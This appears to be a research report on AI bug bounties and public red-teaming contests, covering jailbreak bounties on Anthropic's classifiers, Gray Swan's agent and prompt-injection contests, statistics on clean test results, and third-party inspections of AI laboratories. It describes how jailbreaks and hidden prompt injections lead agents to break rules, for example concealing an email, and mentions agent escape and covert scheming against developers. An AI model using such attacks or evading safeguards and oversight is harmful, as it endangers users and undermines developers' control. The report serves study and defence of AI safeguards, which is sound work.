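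Company policies on AI faults have been changing quickly. The earliest that the researchers found dates from December 2018, when Tripadvisor excluded its AI product from its bounty. Seven companies changed their AI rules in 2023 and at least twenty in 2024. A count from August 2025 is therefore a poor guide to any single company's rules at the end of 2026, but it gives a better idea of which kinds of fault companies find easy to accept.

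Piao and colleagues also compared the policies with public reports of harm. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the incidents they linked to these companies in the AI Incident Database, yet only 5% of the companies accepted reports of such problems. The database relies heavily on news coverage, and a chatbot saying something awful is more likely to make the news than a quiet theft of data, so the true gap is probably smaller. The researchers recommend that companies at least keep track of these reports, but do not ask companies to pay for them.

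Many of the companies also build on somebody else's model. A person who finds a fault in a shopping assistant may not know which developer's model it uses, and the shop can't retrain that model. The researchers suggest that such companies should either forward reports to the developer or name the models they use and point people to the right policy. Even if the shop forwards a jailbreak, the developer's public bounty may well exclude it.

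## What have bounties and public red-teaming contests found?

Developers have published much more about contests with an end date than about their standing bounties. In 2021, Twitter ran one of the earliest contests, inviting people to look for bias in the software that cropped photographs for previews. The winner received $3,500 for showing that the software favoured faces that looked younger, slimmer and lighter-skinned. At the hacker convention DEF CON in August 2023, more than 2,000 people took turns attacking chatbots from eight companies. Each had less than an hour, which is enough to find common failures but not to test a strong safeguard properly. Later contests have given people days or weeks.

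### Two attempts on Anthropic's filters

Anthropic's first bounty on its Constitutional Classifiers is the best-documented case of many people searching hard for a universal jailbreak and not finding one. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that 800 people applied, Anthropic invited 405, and 183 of those made a serious attempt. Over two months, they looked for a single method that would get Claude to answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

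Anthropic accepted an answer if it scored at least half as high for detail as the answer the model would give without safeguards. For most of the programme, testers could resubmit once after learning which of their answers had passed. None of the 113 reports had passing answers to all ten questions. Nine had passing answers to more than six, but none had more than five when Anthropic required the full detail of the model without safeguards.

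One report did seem to succeed. Anthropic had installed the filters wrongly, so a short stretch of text still reached the user after a filter had flagged the answer. Anthropic did not count this as a universal jailbreak, because the filter itself had worked. An attacker could exploit either kind of failure, though, so this was probably one of the bounty's more useful findings.

Anthropic paid testers $95,000, including almost $3,000 for answering surveys about hours worked. It used those surveys and its usage logs to estimate that testers had spent 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. The average pay was about $20 an hour, which is not much for specialists.

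The filters in this test also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website, so Anthropic could not have put them in a product. Refusing that much also makes attacks much easier to block. Anthropic's next version used a smaller model, a longer list of permitted content and new thresholds. It raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and still blocked over 95% of a set of machine-generated attacks. These changes mainly dealt with the filters' cost and excessive refusals, which Anthropic could have measured without a bounty.

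In February 2025 Anthropic let the public attack a system that filtered chemical weapons content. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that over a week, 339 participants held more than 300,000 chats and spent about 3,700 hours trying to get answers to eight questions. Nobody got through all eight in the first five days. Four participants did in the last two, and Anthropic judged one of their methods universal and another borderline. It had promised $30,000 in prizes but paid $55,000 so that all four received something.

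People put roughly the same effort into both tests, yet only the public one produced a universal jailbreak. But the public challenge had fewer questions on a narrower subject, and an automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough. Its filters were presumably also less strict, since Anthropic had by then found a way to reduce refusals.

Anthropic left the filters unchanged all week, though in ordinary use it could have investigated people who repeatedly triggered them. It said it would use the results in later versions. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Persic and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor, which Anthropic again tested with help from HackerOne. FAR.AI and the British and American governments' AI institutes also attacked versions of the successor.

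### Contests on AI agents

Gray Swan, a security company that hosts red-teaming contests, ran a much larger one with the UK AI Security Institute from 8 March to 6 April 2025. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) gives the results. Contestants tried to make agents built on 22 models break their rules in 44 simulated settings, for example by disclosing another patient's medical records. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts, and more than 62,000 of these (about 3.4%) succeeded. Every model failed repeatedly on every targeted behaviour.

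According to Gray Swan, the prize pool was $171,800, with contributions from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and others, and 161 people won cash. That is less than $3 for each successful attack. The cost was low because an attack only had to make one agent break one rule, while Anthropic's testers had to find a method that worked on a whole set of questions.

Success rates for individual models ranged from 1.47% to 6.49%, according to Gray Swan. The published averages by type of attack were 27.1% for attacks hidden in material the agent read (prompt injection) and 5.7% for attacks typed directly to it. These averages must use a different denominator, because the overall average of 12.7% is higher than the rate for any single model. The difference between them still suggests that prompt injection was much more effective.

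Gray Swan's next big contest, in late 2025, was entirely about prompt injection. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent do something harmful and show no sign of it in its reply. For example, an assistant asked to check for urgent emails might mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report 8,648 successes in 271,588 attempts by 464 people competing for a $40,000 prize pool. The success rate was 3.2% across all attempts and 12.8% across the attacks that participants chose to submit for judging.

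Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 resisted attacks best, with 0.5% of attempts succeeding, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did worst, with 8.5%. Contestants succeeded against Opus in 13 of 37 scenarios and against Gemini in all 37.

An attack that works can be used again, so a 0.5% success rate does not mean that an attacker needs about 200 tries for every success. When the organisers reran successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. Attacks that had succeeded against Opus also worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. None of the attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus. A successful attack on Opus, the strongest model, is therefore much more useful to an attacker than one on a weak model.

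The organisers gave each developer the attacks on its own models and gave the full data to the British and American institutes. They published only 95 attacks, all of which worked on Qwen3 but not on any of the closed models. It is hard to tell what the developers did with the data. When the collected attacks were replayed, 45% succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% against the newer Gemini 3 Pro, but Google may well have built the newer model before it saw the attacks.

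Gray Swan has since run the contest repeatedly. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, lists editions in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August. On 20 October Gray Swan announced a $300,000 challenge. OpenAI had offered $500,000 the year before, so the "largest-ever prize pool" described in Gray Swan's *Latest News* can only mean the largest of Gray Swan's own contests. According to Reflection's November report, a three-week public bounty on agents in the form that companies deploy was still in progress. This appears to be the same challenge.

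### OpenAI's open-weight challenge

On 5 August 2025 OpenAI released two models whose weights anyone could download and offered a $500,000 prize fund for new flaws in the smaller one, gpt-oss-20b, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Contestants chose what to look for, such as deception or deliberate underperformance on tests, instead of working from a fixed list of forbidden questions. They then wrote up what they found.

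More than 5,900 people took part in OpenAI's contest, according to MCML's *Top 20 in OpenAI’s Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025), and they submitted just over 600 entries. The judges chose ten winners, including the company Holistic AI. The contest has no success rate to compare with Gray Swan's, because every team was looking for something different.

Fifteen teams presented their work at a closing workshop. *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded*, an account by the contestant ndurner, mentions that one team's finding also applied to o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model. If this is common, an open model is a convenient place to look for flaws in closed ones, since researchers can examine its internal workings and can't be banned for testing it.

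Soon after the launch, Weedon (2025) asked in *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI 'Safety'* whether the findings would lead to real changes or "merely documentation". OpenAI does not seem to have published an answer.

| Contest or bounty | Participants | Effort | Result | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's classifier bounty (results January 2025) | 183 active | About 4,720 hours | No universal jailbreak in 113 reports | $95,000 paid |
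| Anthropic's public challenge (February 2025) | 339 | About 3,700 hours | One universal jailbreak; four participants cleared every question | $55,000 paid |
| Gray Swan and UK AI Security Institute (March–April 2025) | Almost 2,000 | About 1.8 million attempts | More than 62,000 successes | $171,800 pool |
| OpenAI's open-weight challenge (August 2025) | More than 5,900 | More than 600 entries | Ten winning entries | $500,000 fund |
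| Gray Swan's prompt-injection contest (late 2025) | 464 | 271,588 attempts | 8,648 successes | $40,000 pool |

### The standing programmes

Much less is publicly known about standing bounties. OpenAI's security bounty rewarded reports of 409 ordinary software flaws between April 2023 and March 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine, or about twelve a month.

*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum from around June 2026, gives the best available count for OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty. It found that the programme had rewarded six reports in total and that the average payment over the previous three months was $250. Because $250 is the minimum reward, every payment in those three months must have been $250.

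The post dates the programme's start to July 2025, but OpenAI announced it in March 2026. OpenAI may have run it privately first, or the author may have confused it with the first bio bounty, which opened in July 2025. The programme had rewarded about one report every two months if it started in July 2025, or about two a month if it started in March 2026. Both rates are far below the security bounty's.

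The author's best guess is that OpenAI's systems are already mostly robust. That is possible, but OpenAI's models also failed in both of Gray Swan's contests. The total of six rewards may reflect the programme's rules, which exclude jailbreaks and any attack that works less than half the time, more than how often OpenAI's agents fail.

### What an unclaimed bounty proves

If attempts on a safeguard are independent and each has the same chance *p* of succeeding, the chance that *n* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* were 1%, 300 attempts would all fail only about 5% of the time, so after 300 failures in a row it is reasonable to believe that *p* is below 1%. In general, *n* failures in a row suggest, with 95% confidence, that *p* is below about 3/*n*.

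Applying this rule to Anthropic's first bounty requires a definition of an attempt. Testers write each message in light of the last reply, so single messages don't count as separate attempts. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, argues that an expert who sends a hundred messages in this way has made one attempt. By that count, Anthropic's 183 active testers made 183 attempts of about 26 hours each. Under the rule, the chance that a similar person would find a universal jailbreak in that time is below 3/183, or about 1.6%.

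In the public challenge, one of 339 participants (0.3%) found a universal jailbreak. Even if the two systems had been identical, this would not have contradicted the bounty's result, which did not rule out a system that one person in 300 could break. Against such a system, 1,000 attackers would have about a 95% chance of at least one success, and whoever succeeded could share the method with the rest.

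The rule also assumes that attempts are independent, but testers read the same published work and copy one another's ideas. Kaur describes a standard correction. If 300 attempts come in groups of 25, and the results within each group have a correlation of 0.1, they carry about as much information as 88 independent attempts. The upper limit then rises from 1% to about 3.4%, though the adjustment is only approximate.

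People also get better with practice. All four people who cleared Anthropic's public challenge did so on the last two of its seven days. If each had been equally likely to succeed on any day, the chance of this would have been (2/7)^4, or about 0.7%. The prizes Anthropic announced on the third day may also have made people try harder. If Anthropic had ended the challenge after five days, it would have reported that no one had cleared it.

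A contest's findings can also depend heavily on a few people. In Gray Swan's late-2025 contest, Dziemian and colleagues found a family of nearly identical attacks, all submitted by one person, that worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. Without that entrant, the organisers might not have known about the weakness.

Contestants also differ from real attackers, which makes the results too pessimistic in some respects and too optimistic in others. Gray Swan's contestants could read the agent's earlier conversation and knew what they had to make it do, whereas a real attacker would often have to guess. Anthropic's contestants could see from the grader when an answer was good enough, which a would-be poisoner could learn only by trying the instructions. But a real attacker may have much longer than 26 hours and a stronger motive than $20 an hour, and has no reason to stop at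 the half-detailed answers that earned a bounty. CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, argues that contests give a better idea of how defences would hold up against real adversaries. They are probably better than a fixed list of questions, because people can adapt to a defence.

### How much should a clean result change anyone's mind?

Kaur argues that red teaming can provide evidence of safety as well as reveal danger, and that the value of a clean result depends on how rare the harm is.

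Kaur compares a model that gives harmful answers to a share *p* of test prompts with a safer model that does so half as often. Suppose someone thinks a new model is equally likely to be either one. She runs 520 prompts, the size of a widely used benchmark, and gets no harmful answers. Her odds that it is the worse model should be multiplied by ((1 − *p*)/(1 − *p*/2))^520.

| Harm rate of the worse model | Odds multiplied by | Probability that she has the worse model |
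|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.07 | 7% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.77 | 44% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.97 | 49% |

The clean result is strong evidence when the harm is common but almost no evidence when it is rare. In the last row, a single harmful answer would have raised the probability from 50% to 66%, while 520 harmless ones lowered it by only about one percentage point. A tester needs about 30,000 independent prompts to have a 95% chance of catching a model that does harm once in 10,000 prompts. The largest of the eight test suites that Kaur examined had 2,100 prompts.

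Kaur's conclusion that clean results are weak evidence hardly depends on the choice to compare two rather similar models. If the alternative were a model that never did harm, the 44% in the table would fall only to 37%. Kaur also assumes the harm rates, because hardly anyone has measured them for the most dangerous subjects, and this weakness is harder to fix.

Skilled attackers can provide much better evidence than a long list of prompts. If a team would break an unsafe system 90% of the time and a safe one 10% of the time, one failure by that team lowers the probability that the system is unsafe from 50% to 10%. But if the team would break even the safe system 85% of the time, its failure was mostly bad luck, and the probability falls only to 40%. Interpreting a failed attack therefore requires knowing how often the same people break systems that are known to be weak or strong. Developers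 often have a weak system available, but Kaur notes that almost none of them report how the same attackers did against it.

Anthropic came fairly close to doing so. Sharma and colleagues point out that established universal jailbreaks work on models without the filters, yet none of the successful reports relied on them. When they replayed a sample of the testers' prompts, about 14% succeeded against the model's ordinary safety training alone, compared with 0.5% when both filters were on. The testers had written those prompts to get past the filters, often by changing the meaning of the question, so 14% probably understates how easily they could have broken the unfiltered model. The bounty is therefore good evidence that the filters made universal jailbreaks much harder to find, but poor evidence that nobody could find one.

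Even a very large test that finds no harm is evidence of safety only under the conditions it covers, unless there is some reason to think those conditions are similar to real use. A model might be safe in every language the testers tried and fail constantly in another. Kaur found that two popular benchmarks look quite unlike ordinary users' questions. They may look more like real attacks, but researchers have no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

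The testers in Anthropic's bounty attacked filters that refused 44% of ordinary traffic, so the system itself also differed from a usable product. Using the bounty as evidence about a usable product's filters requires assuming that a much less strict version would stop the same people. The public challenge gives some reason to doubt that, because participants found one universal jailbreak in a week.

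## Can a philanthropy run a bounty on a model it does not own?

A philanthropy can offer a reward for finding flaws in another organization's model, just as the Ford Foundation helped fund rewards for finding flaws in open-source software. But its money doesn't give anyone permission to attack a closed model or oblige the developer to fix anything. People have discussed such bounties since 2018. So far, philanthropies seem to have mostly funded testing that avoids these problems or that the developer accepts.

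### From a research question to a proposal

In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a report on how criminals and governments might misuse AI, Brundage, Avin and colleagues asked whether charities could pay for reports of AI vulnerabilities where vendors would not. Avin, Belfield and colleagues proposed bounties for bias and safety problems as well in *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (2021). The Algorithmic Justice League, a nonprofit that campaigns against biased software, then studied how bug bounties might apply to social harms. Including these harms strengthened the argument for charitable funding, because vendors have less reason to pay for reports of bias than for reports of stolen data. When an employer buys a biased hiring tool, for example, the bias harms rejected applicants, who are not the vendor's customers.

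By 2023 supporters had worked out how a trial might run. They argued that people who dismiss AI risks as speculation would find a documented failure hard to ignore. They also argued that prize money would attract skilled people who had never worked on AI safety, and that a large set of reports would show which kinds of attack were most common.

The supporters also saw reasons for caution. Developers can't repair a model as quickly as ordinary software, so a report does less good. The closest AI precedent had produced fewer useful examples than other ways of testing. As models became more capable, people searching for failures might cause an accident or spread dangerous knowledge, while the field would gain less from new recruits. The supporters still thought trials were worth running, since an organiser can stop one at the first sign of danger. They were much less sure about permanent programmes,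 and wanted organisers to review the risks every year.

They expected each trial to cost between $50,000 and $500,000 and to take one to six months of a manager's time. Ordinary bug bounties attracted about one participant for every $50 of prize money. The public AI contests of 2025 (OpenAI's open-weight challenge and both of Gray Swan's contests) attracted about one for every $85. At that rate, a charity could expect about 600 entrants for $50,000 and nearly 6,000 for $500,000, though many would probably try for an hour and leave. Anthropic's first bounty, which was invitation-only, cost about $520 for each person who made a serious attempt.

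The supporters recommended three designs, and developers have since tried something close to two of them.

| Design | Who would run it | Who could enter | Suggested top prize | Closest programme since |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for showing a dangerous capability | An independent evaluation group | The public | $1 million | No close match |
| Open contest with a panel of judges | The developer | The public | $10,000 | OpenAI's open-weight challenge (2025) |
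| Tests of private systems | The developer | Invited specialists | $100,000 | Anthropic's bounty on an unreleased safeguard (2024) |

They liked the independent version best. An outside group would decide in advance which capabilities count as dangerous, then pay anyone who got a publicly available model to show one. It would publish every submission it judged safe to release. A single winner of the suggested $1 million prize would cost twice the budget suggested for the most expensive trial, so a charity would have to offer a smaller prize or keep a reserve.

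Gray Swan's contests come closest to this design. The latest pays for jailbreaks of models from leading AI companies, according to *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026). But Gray Swan is a business, and developers contributed to the prizes for its large 2025 contest, so these contests don't show that a charity could run one without developers' help.

Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit that helped organise the 2023 DEF CON event, took a different approach with the bias bounties it began in 2024. One asked contestants to build software that recognises extremist propaganda in images. A contest like that doesn't need a developer's permission, because contestants make a new tool rather than attack a company's product. Anyone may then use the tool, as with a SafeBench benchmark. But this kind of contest can't establish whether the safeguards on a particular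 commercial chatbot work.

### Testing without permission

A closed model runs on its developer's computers, and people who use it accept the developer's terms of service. Those terms commonly forbid attempts to get round safeguards, so a tester could be sued for breach of contract. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act also makes unauthorised access to a computer a crime. The Department of Justice told federal prosecutors in 2022 not to bring charges over good-faith security research. That policy gives a charity's testers limited protection, because it is unclear whether a chatbot's racist answer counts as a security flaw, and because companies can still sue. A company might also sue the charity for paying people to break its terms.

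A company might well avoid suing a charity because it would look bad, but it can ban an account easily and without attracting attention. To the developer, a tester trying to find a jailbreak looks the same as a would-be poisoner. If the developer closed an account after three flagged messages and it took a tester a hundred to find a jailbreak, she would need 34 accounts. OpenAI treats ways of evading a ban as a separate flaw, so she would also be breaking another of its rules.

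A tester in a charity's bounty would learn less from each attempt than one in a developer's own programme. She sees only the product's final response, and often can't tell whether the model refused or a filter stopped the answer. The charity can't find out by replaying prompts with the filters off, as Anthropic could. The developer may also change the product during the contest, so an attack that worked on Monday may fail when the judges try it on Friday. The charity would therefore need to judge entries within hours. It would also have to pay for the model use that Anthropic gives its testers free.

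A valid report doesn't oblige the developer to fix anything. Someone who finds an ordinary software flaw can press a slow vendor by threatening to publish it after a fixed period, often 90 days. That threat is reasonable when the vendor can write a patch and users can protect themselves by installing it or switching the product off. But publishing a way to get a model's help with a pathogen would arm attackers, and the people at risk could do nothing to protect themselves. The developer knows that a responsible charity won't publish such a finding.

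A charity can still publish how well each product resisted attack without publishing the attacks. In July 2026, the nonprofit FAR.AI launched a public ranking of the safeguards on leading models. Its press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), claims a hundredfold difference between the safeguards. A ranking like this gives customers and regulators a reason to press the weaker companies, and it may do more than a private report that a developer can ignore. But a charity can produce a ranking without a bounty by using its own staff, who are easier to supervise than several hundred outside participants.

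A successful bounty on dangerous biology would leave the charity holding working jailbreaks and the answers they produced. It would need secure storage, biologists to judge the answers, and a rule about who else may see them. The finder would still know the method after being paid, and losing contestants may have found useful fragments too. An organiser could avoid dangerous answers by having people attack a harmless rule, such as a ban on cake recipes. But only the developer can build such a rule into the model's training and filters, so this also requires the developer's cooperation.

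Funders already turn down some grants because of dangers like these. Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC), which helps arrange the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants, can object to a proposal if it thinks the risks outweigh the benefits. In 2026 it asked a panel of outside organisations to comment on 30 to 35 proposed grants, according to Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026). Four members, including the Center for AI Safety and FAR.AI, agreed to be named, and another five are anonymous. SFC tells the fund's recommenders how many members were for and against a grant, but shares each member's answer only with its own staff and funders.

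The panel only advises. SFC first told the recommenders that the panel could veto grants, but now calls that a miscommunication. SFC expects to decline more AI-related grants if the world sees more "AI-related chaos", and to consult the panel more often. This fits the caution of 2023. A bounty that a funder would support on today's model might be too dangerous on a later one.

### Safe harbours

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers make two promises to outside researchers. The legal promise is not to sue over good-faith testing that follows the developer's rules for reporting flaws. The technical promise is not to close a researcher's account for that testing. The technical promise probably matters more from day to day, because a researcher who is locked out of the product can't test it, even if they are safe from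 lawsuits.

The obvious objection is that criminals would claim to be researchers. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues suggested that developers could let universities or nonprofits vet people in advance and give those who lose their accounts a fair appeal. A charity could fund this vetting without owning a model or offering prizes. Vetting would help every approved researcher, including those whose work no bounty covers, so it is closer to shared infrastructure than a bounty is.

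A promise not to punish researchers doesn't ensure that anyone reads their reports. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) also proposes standard flaw reports, broad disclosure programmes, and a way to send one report to every affected developer. The FLARE-AI form grew out of the same line of work.

Developers have adopted these ideas only in part. OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty lets the public test agents for harmful behaviour, which is a step towards a broad disclosure programme, but it excludes jailbreaks. OpenAI and Anthropic allow jailbreak testing in their private bounties, but only by people they accept and under confidentiality agreements.

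A charity could top up the rewards a developer already offers. If OpenAI paid $250 for a valid report about an agent, a charity might add $2,000. The tester would have OpenAI's permission, and OpenAI would triage the reports. This resembles the Internet Bug Bounty, where outside donors paid for reports that a project had already confirmed. But the charity would be subsidising a company that can easily afford larger rewards, and OpenAI would still decide which flaws count and when anyone may publish them. The top-up would be easier to defend if OpenAI agreed in return to publish its findings sooner.

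### Models that anyone can download

Many of these obstacles disappear when a developer publishes a model's weights. A tester can run the model on her own machine, where the developer can't ban her or see her questions. She can also examine the model's internal workings and keep an unchanged copy so that judges can repeat her result, though she still has to follow the model's licence. OpenAI ran its $500,000 challenge on a model with published weights, and a charity could have run much the same contest without asking the company.

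Paying for jailbreaks of such a model would make little sense. Researchers spent less than $200 retraining Llama 2 so that it almost never refused harmful requests. If anyone can remove the refusals that cheaply, a $25,000 reward for finding a way around them would reveal almost nothing new. A charity would do better to reward findings that matter whether or not the model refuses, such as bias, deception or a dangerous ability that its developer had missed. The independent design of 2023 therefore suits these models quite well.

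Flaws in an open-weight model are harder to fix and to keep secret, because the developer can't recall copies that people have downloaded. If a contestant discovers that the model gives expert help with a pathogen, the finding stays useful to attackers for as long as anyone keeps a copy. The developer can fully act on such a discovery only before release, when testing requires its permission.

### A prize for inspections

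In October 2026, SFC announced a prize for inspecting AI developers with their consent. According to *公益组织SFC设立ISPA前沿AI实验室互审奖金* (杨, 2026), a report on the Chinese technology site DoNews, SFC is offering non-governmental organisations between $5 million and $20 million to get leading AI laboratories to help inspect one another. SFC calls these inspections "independently supervised and peer-assisted", or ISPA. They concern dangers that arise before a model's release, such as someone stealing the model or an AI agent escaping its developer's closed test environment. An escaped or stolen model could harm rival laboratories as well as the public, so the rivals have their own reason to help.

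Each inspection has three parties:

- The independent supervisor is a non-governmental group with expertise in auditing AI. It starts the inspection, has the main responsibility for it and acts for the public.
- The peer assistant is another leading laboratory, which the supervisor hires as a contractor to supply experts, computing power and AI tools.
- The inspected laboratory agrees to the inspection in order to improve its security and earn trust for the improvements.

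For example, METR might lead an inspection of OpenAI and hire security engineers from Google to help. If OpenAI's engineers later helped METR inspect Google, that would be a separate inspection. Hiring from rivals is sensible because few people outside the leading laboratories know how to secure such systems. But it requires a company to let a competitor's staff look at its defences, so the supervisor would have to limit what they see while still showing them enough to be useful.

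Jaan Tallinn will contribute at least $5 million, and will add up to $5 million more at a ratio of one to two with other funders. The advertised maximum of $20 million implies that he gives one dollar for every two from them. According to Estonian World's *Estonian tech pioneer Jaan Tallinn named to the TIME100 Philanthropy list*, he was an early investor in DeepMind and Anthropic and has helped direct about $150 million to more than 300 projects, including METR, through the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

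| Other funders give | Tallinn's first contribution | Tallinn's match | Total prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $5 million | $0 | $5 million |
| $4 million | $5 million | $2 million | $11 million |
| $10 million | $5 million | $5 million | $20 million |

Another donor's dollar therefore adds $1.50 to the prize, but it may add less than that to total funding for AI safety, because Tallinn might otherwise have given his 50 cents to a different project in the field.

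Getting the laboratory's consent deals with most of the obstacles to a third-party bounty. Inspectors who have permission do not have to fear a lawsuit or a ban, and they can examine systems that outside users cannot reach. Dangerous findings can stay with a few people under contract. The laboratory may not be obliged to fix what the inspectors find, but it is more likely to do so if it invited them.

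Other agreements from autumn 2026 show how much access a willing developer can give. OpenAI chose METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as outside assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes access to unfinished models, source code, training data and researchers, depending on the evaluation. Apollo will examine two questions that no entrant in a public bounty could investigate properly: whether models, including some unreleased ones, could secretly work against their developer's intentions, and whether existing safeguards would detect this.

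Anthropic has chosen the consulting company Accenture as its first "embedded evaluator", with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic will pay Accenture, but it is also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own funding, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A philanthropy may therefore be able to fund inspections of a willing laboratory without offering a prize. The ISPA prize would mainly add a rival laboratory's help and a focus on leaks and escapes.

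The prize is probably too small to persuade a reluctant laboratory. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, or $200 million a year, which is ten times the full $20 million prize. The money would make much more difference to a nonprofit supervisor, which might need it to hire auditors and pay the peer laboratory's engineers.

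No laboratory appears to have announced an ISPA inspection by early December 2026, though two months is a short time for three organisations to negotiate one. The laboratories that volunteer may also be the ones with the best security, because a laboratory that expects an embarrassing result can decline. A charity could still test that laboratory's products from outside, but it couldn't examine how well the laboratory guards its unreleased models.

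## What do bounty payments encourage, and what do they leave out?

A bounty encourages people to look for the faults it pays for, if they think the search is worth their time. The money alone usually doesn't make the search worthwhile, which affects who takes part.

### A $25,000 reward for $10,000 of work

Suppose a developer offers $25,000 for a universal jailbreak. A tester thinks she has a 5% chance of finding one in 100 hours, and she could earn $100 an hour elsewhere. On average, she would earn $1,250 from the bounty, compared with $10,000 for the same hours elsewhere. Her 5% estimate may be too high. Only one of the 339 people in Anthropic's public challenge found a universal jailbreak, though they spent only about 11 hours each.

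She will also have rivals, and the developer pays only the first person to succeed. If twenty people like her enter and their chances are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one succeeds (1 − 0.95^20). The developer's average payout is therefore about $16,000, or $800 per entrant. Together the twenty put in $200,000 worth of time, so the reward would have to be about $312,000 for them to break even on average.

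| Entrants | Chance that somebody succeeds | Each expects to earn | Reward needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | $1,250 | $200,000 |
| 5 | 23% | $1,130 | $221,000 |
| 20 | 64% | $800 | $312,000 |
| 100 | 99% | $250 | $1,006,000 |

Each additional entrant helps the developer but hurts the other entrants. With twenty entrants, the developer gets $200,000 of skilled work for about $16,000, if it can find that many people willing to enter on those terms.

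Some people will enter. A specialist with a 50% chance of success in 40 hours gives up time worth $4,000 and, against nineteen rivals who each have the ordinary 5% chance, can expect to win about $8,000. Someone with the ordinary chance might enter if her time is worth less than $8 an hour. Another tester may already have a jailbreak from other research and need only write it up. Others want the reputation, enjoy the puzzle or overestimate their chances. Anthropic's first bounty attracted 183 active testers at about $20 an hour, so motives like these matter.

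### What studies of software bounties found

The longer record of software bounties supports parts of this picture. In *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016) studied 35 public programmes on HackerOne and found that a few people accounted for a large share of the bugs. On their fitted curve, if 100 people had each found more than four bugs in a programme, about 32 of them would have found more than eight and ten more than sixteen. The real spread of earnings must be wider, because the data cover only rewarded reports and leave out everyone who searched and earned nothing.

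People also ran out of ideas for finding bugs in a programme. After each bug found, the chance of finding another fell faster than the reward rose, so people could expect to earn more by moving to a newer programme. In the simplest version of the researchers' regression, each programme launched in a given month was associated with about 1.2 fewer reports that month at every existing programme. When a typical programme became ten times older, its rate of discoveries fell to about 40% of the earlier rate.

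Bug bounty programmes with twice as many participants found slightly more than twice as many bugs. Maillart and colleagues take this as support for the theory that people with different skills notice different bugs. Another possible explanation is that popular software attracts more participants and has more bugs to find. A software company can pay a hundred people for a hundred different bugs, but an AI developer that wants one universal jailbreak may pay only once, so extra entrants compete more directly in a red-team bounty.

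The best evidence on the size of rewards comes from Google. In July 2024 it raised its maximum reward for flaws in its most critical systems from $31,337 to $101,010. Wang, Banchio and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, compared the 18 months before the change with the six months from July in *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (2025).

| Kind of bug | Found per month, before | Found per month, after | Average reward, before | Average reward, after |
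|---|---|---|---|---|
| High or critical severity | 9.9 | 15.3 | $2,292 | $7,558 |
| Exceptionally good report | 1.5 | 4.7 | $5,064 | $13,017 |

These figures imply that each additional severe bug cost Google about $17,000, more than twice the new average reward, because Google also paid the higher rates for bugs people would have reported anyway. That could still be worth paying to learn about a flaw in a system that billions of people use.

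The total number of bugs rose by about 37% after Google raised its rewards, but Wang and colleagues could not show that the higher rewards caused this. The evidence is stronger for bugs in the most critical systems, where rewards rose most. Google found about three more of these a month, and its programmes with unchanged rewards showed no similar rise.

The higher rewards attracted a small group of unusually productive people and led veterans to turn to more valuable targets, but they did not increase the number of newcomers. Wang and colleagues suggest that some finders are professionals who compare what different programmes pay, while others come across a bug in ordinary use and report it for whatever the company offers. If red-team bounties work similarly, doubling a reward, as OpenAI did in July 2026, should improve the quality of the testers more than it increases their number. They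 may work differently, though, because a professional can make a living more easily from a steady supply of Google bugs than from the chance of one jailbreak prize.

Neither study measures how often people lose a reward because someone else reported the same flaw first. Wang and colleagues merged duplicates before counting, and Maillart and colleagues had data only on rewarded reports. The closest figure is from Akrites, the open-source security coalition, where about 30% of reports were duplicates. If a finder faced that risk on every valid report, a $1,000 reward would be worth about $700 to her on average.

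### First finders, secrecy and vetting

The case for paying only the first finder is that the developer usually learns less from the second report. If it paid everyone, a finder could also share the method with friends so that they could all claim. But the rule gives testers a reason to hide partial results from one another. Delaney points out in *AI safety prizes* that prizes discourage open science and lead teams to repeat one another's work. He suggests smaller prizes for partial results or promising failures, provided the winners share what they found. In a private bounty, they could share it with the other accepted testers.

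Dropping the first-finder rule would help the twenty testers in the example only a little. Each would expect $1,250 instead of $800, still far less than $10,000. A better reason to pay something for duplicates is that they suggest how easy a jailbreak is to find. If three people independently find the same one within a week, attackers probably can too.

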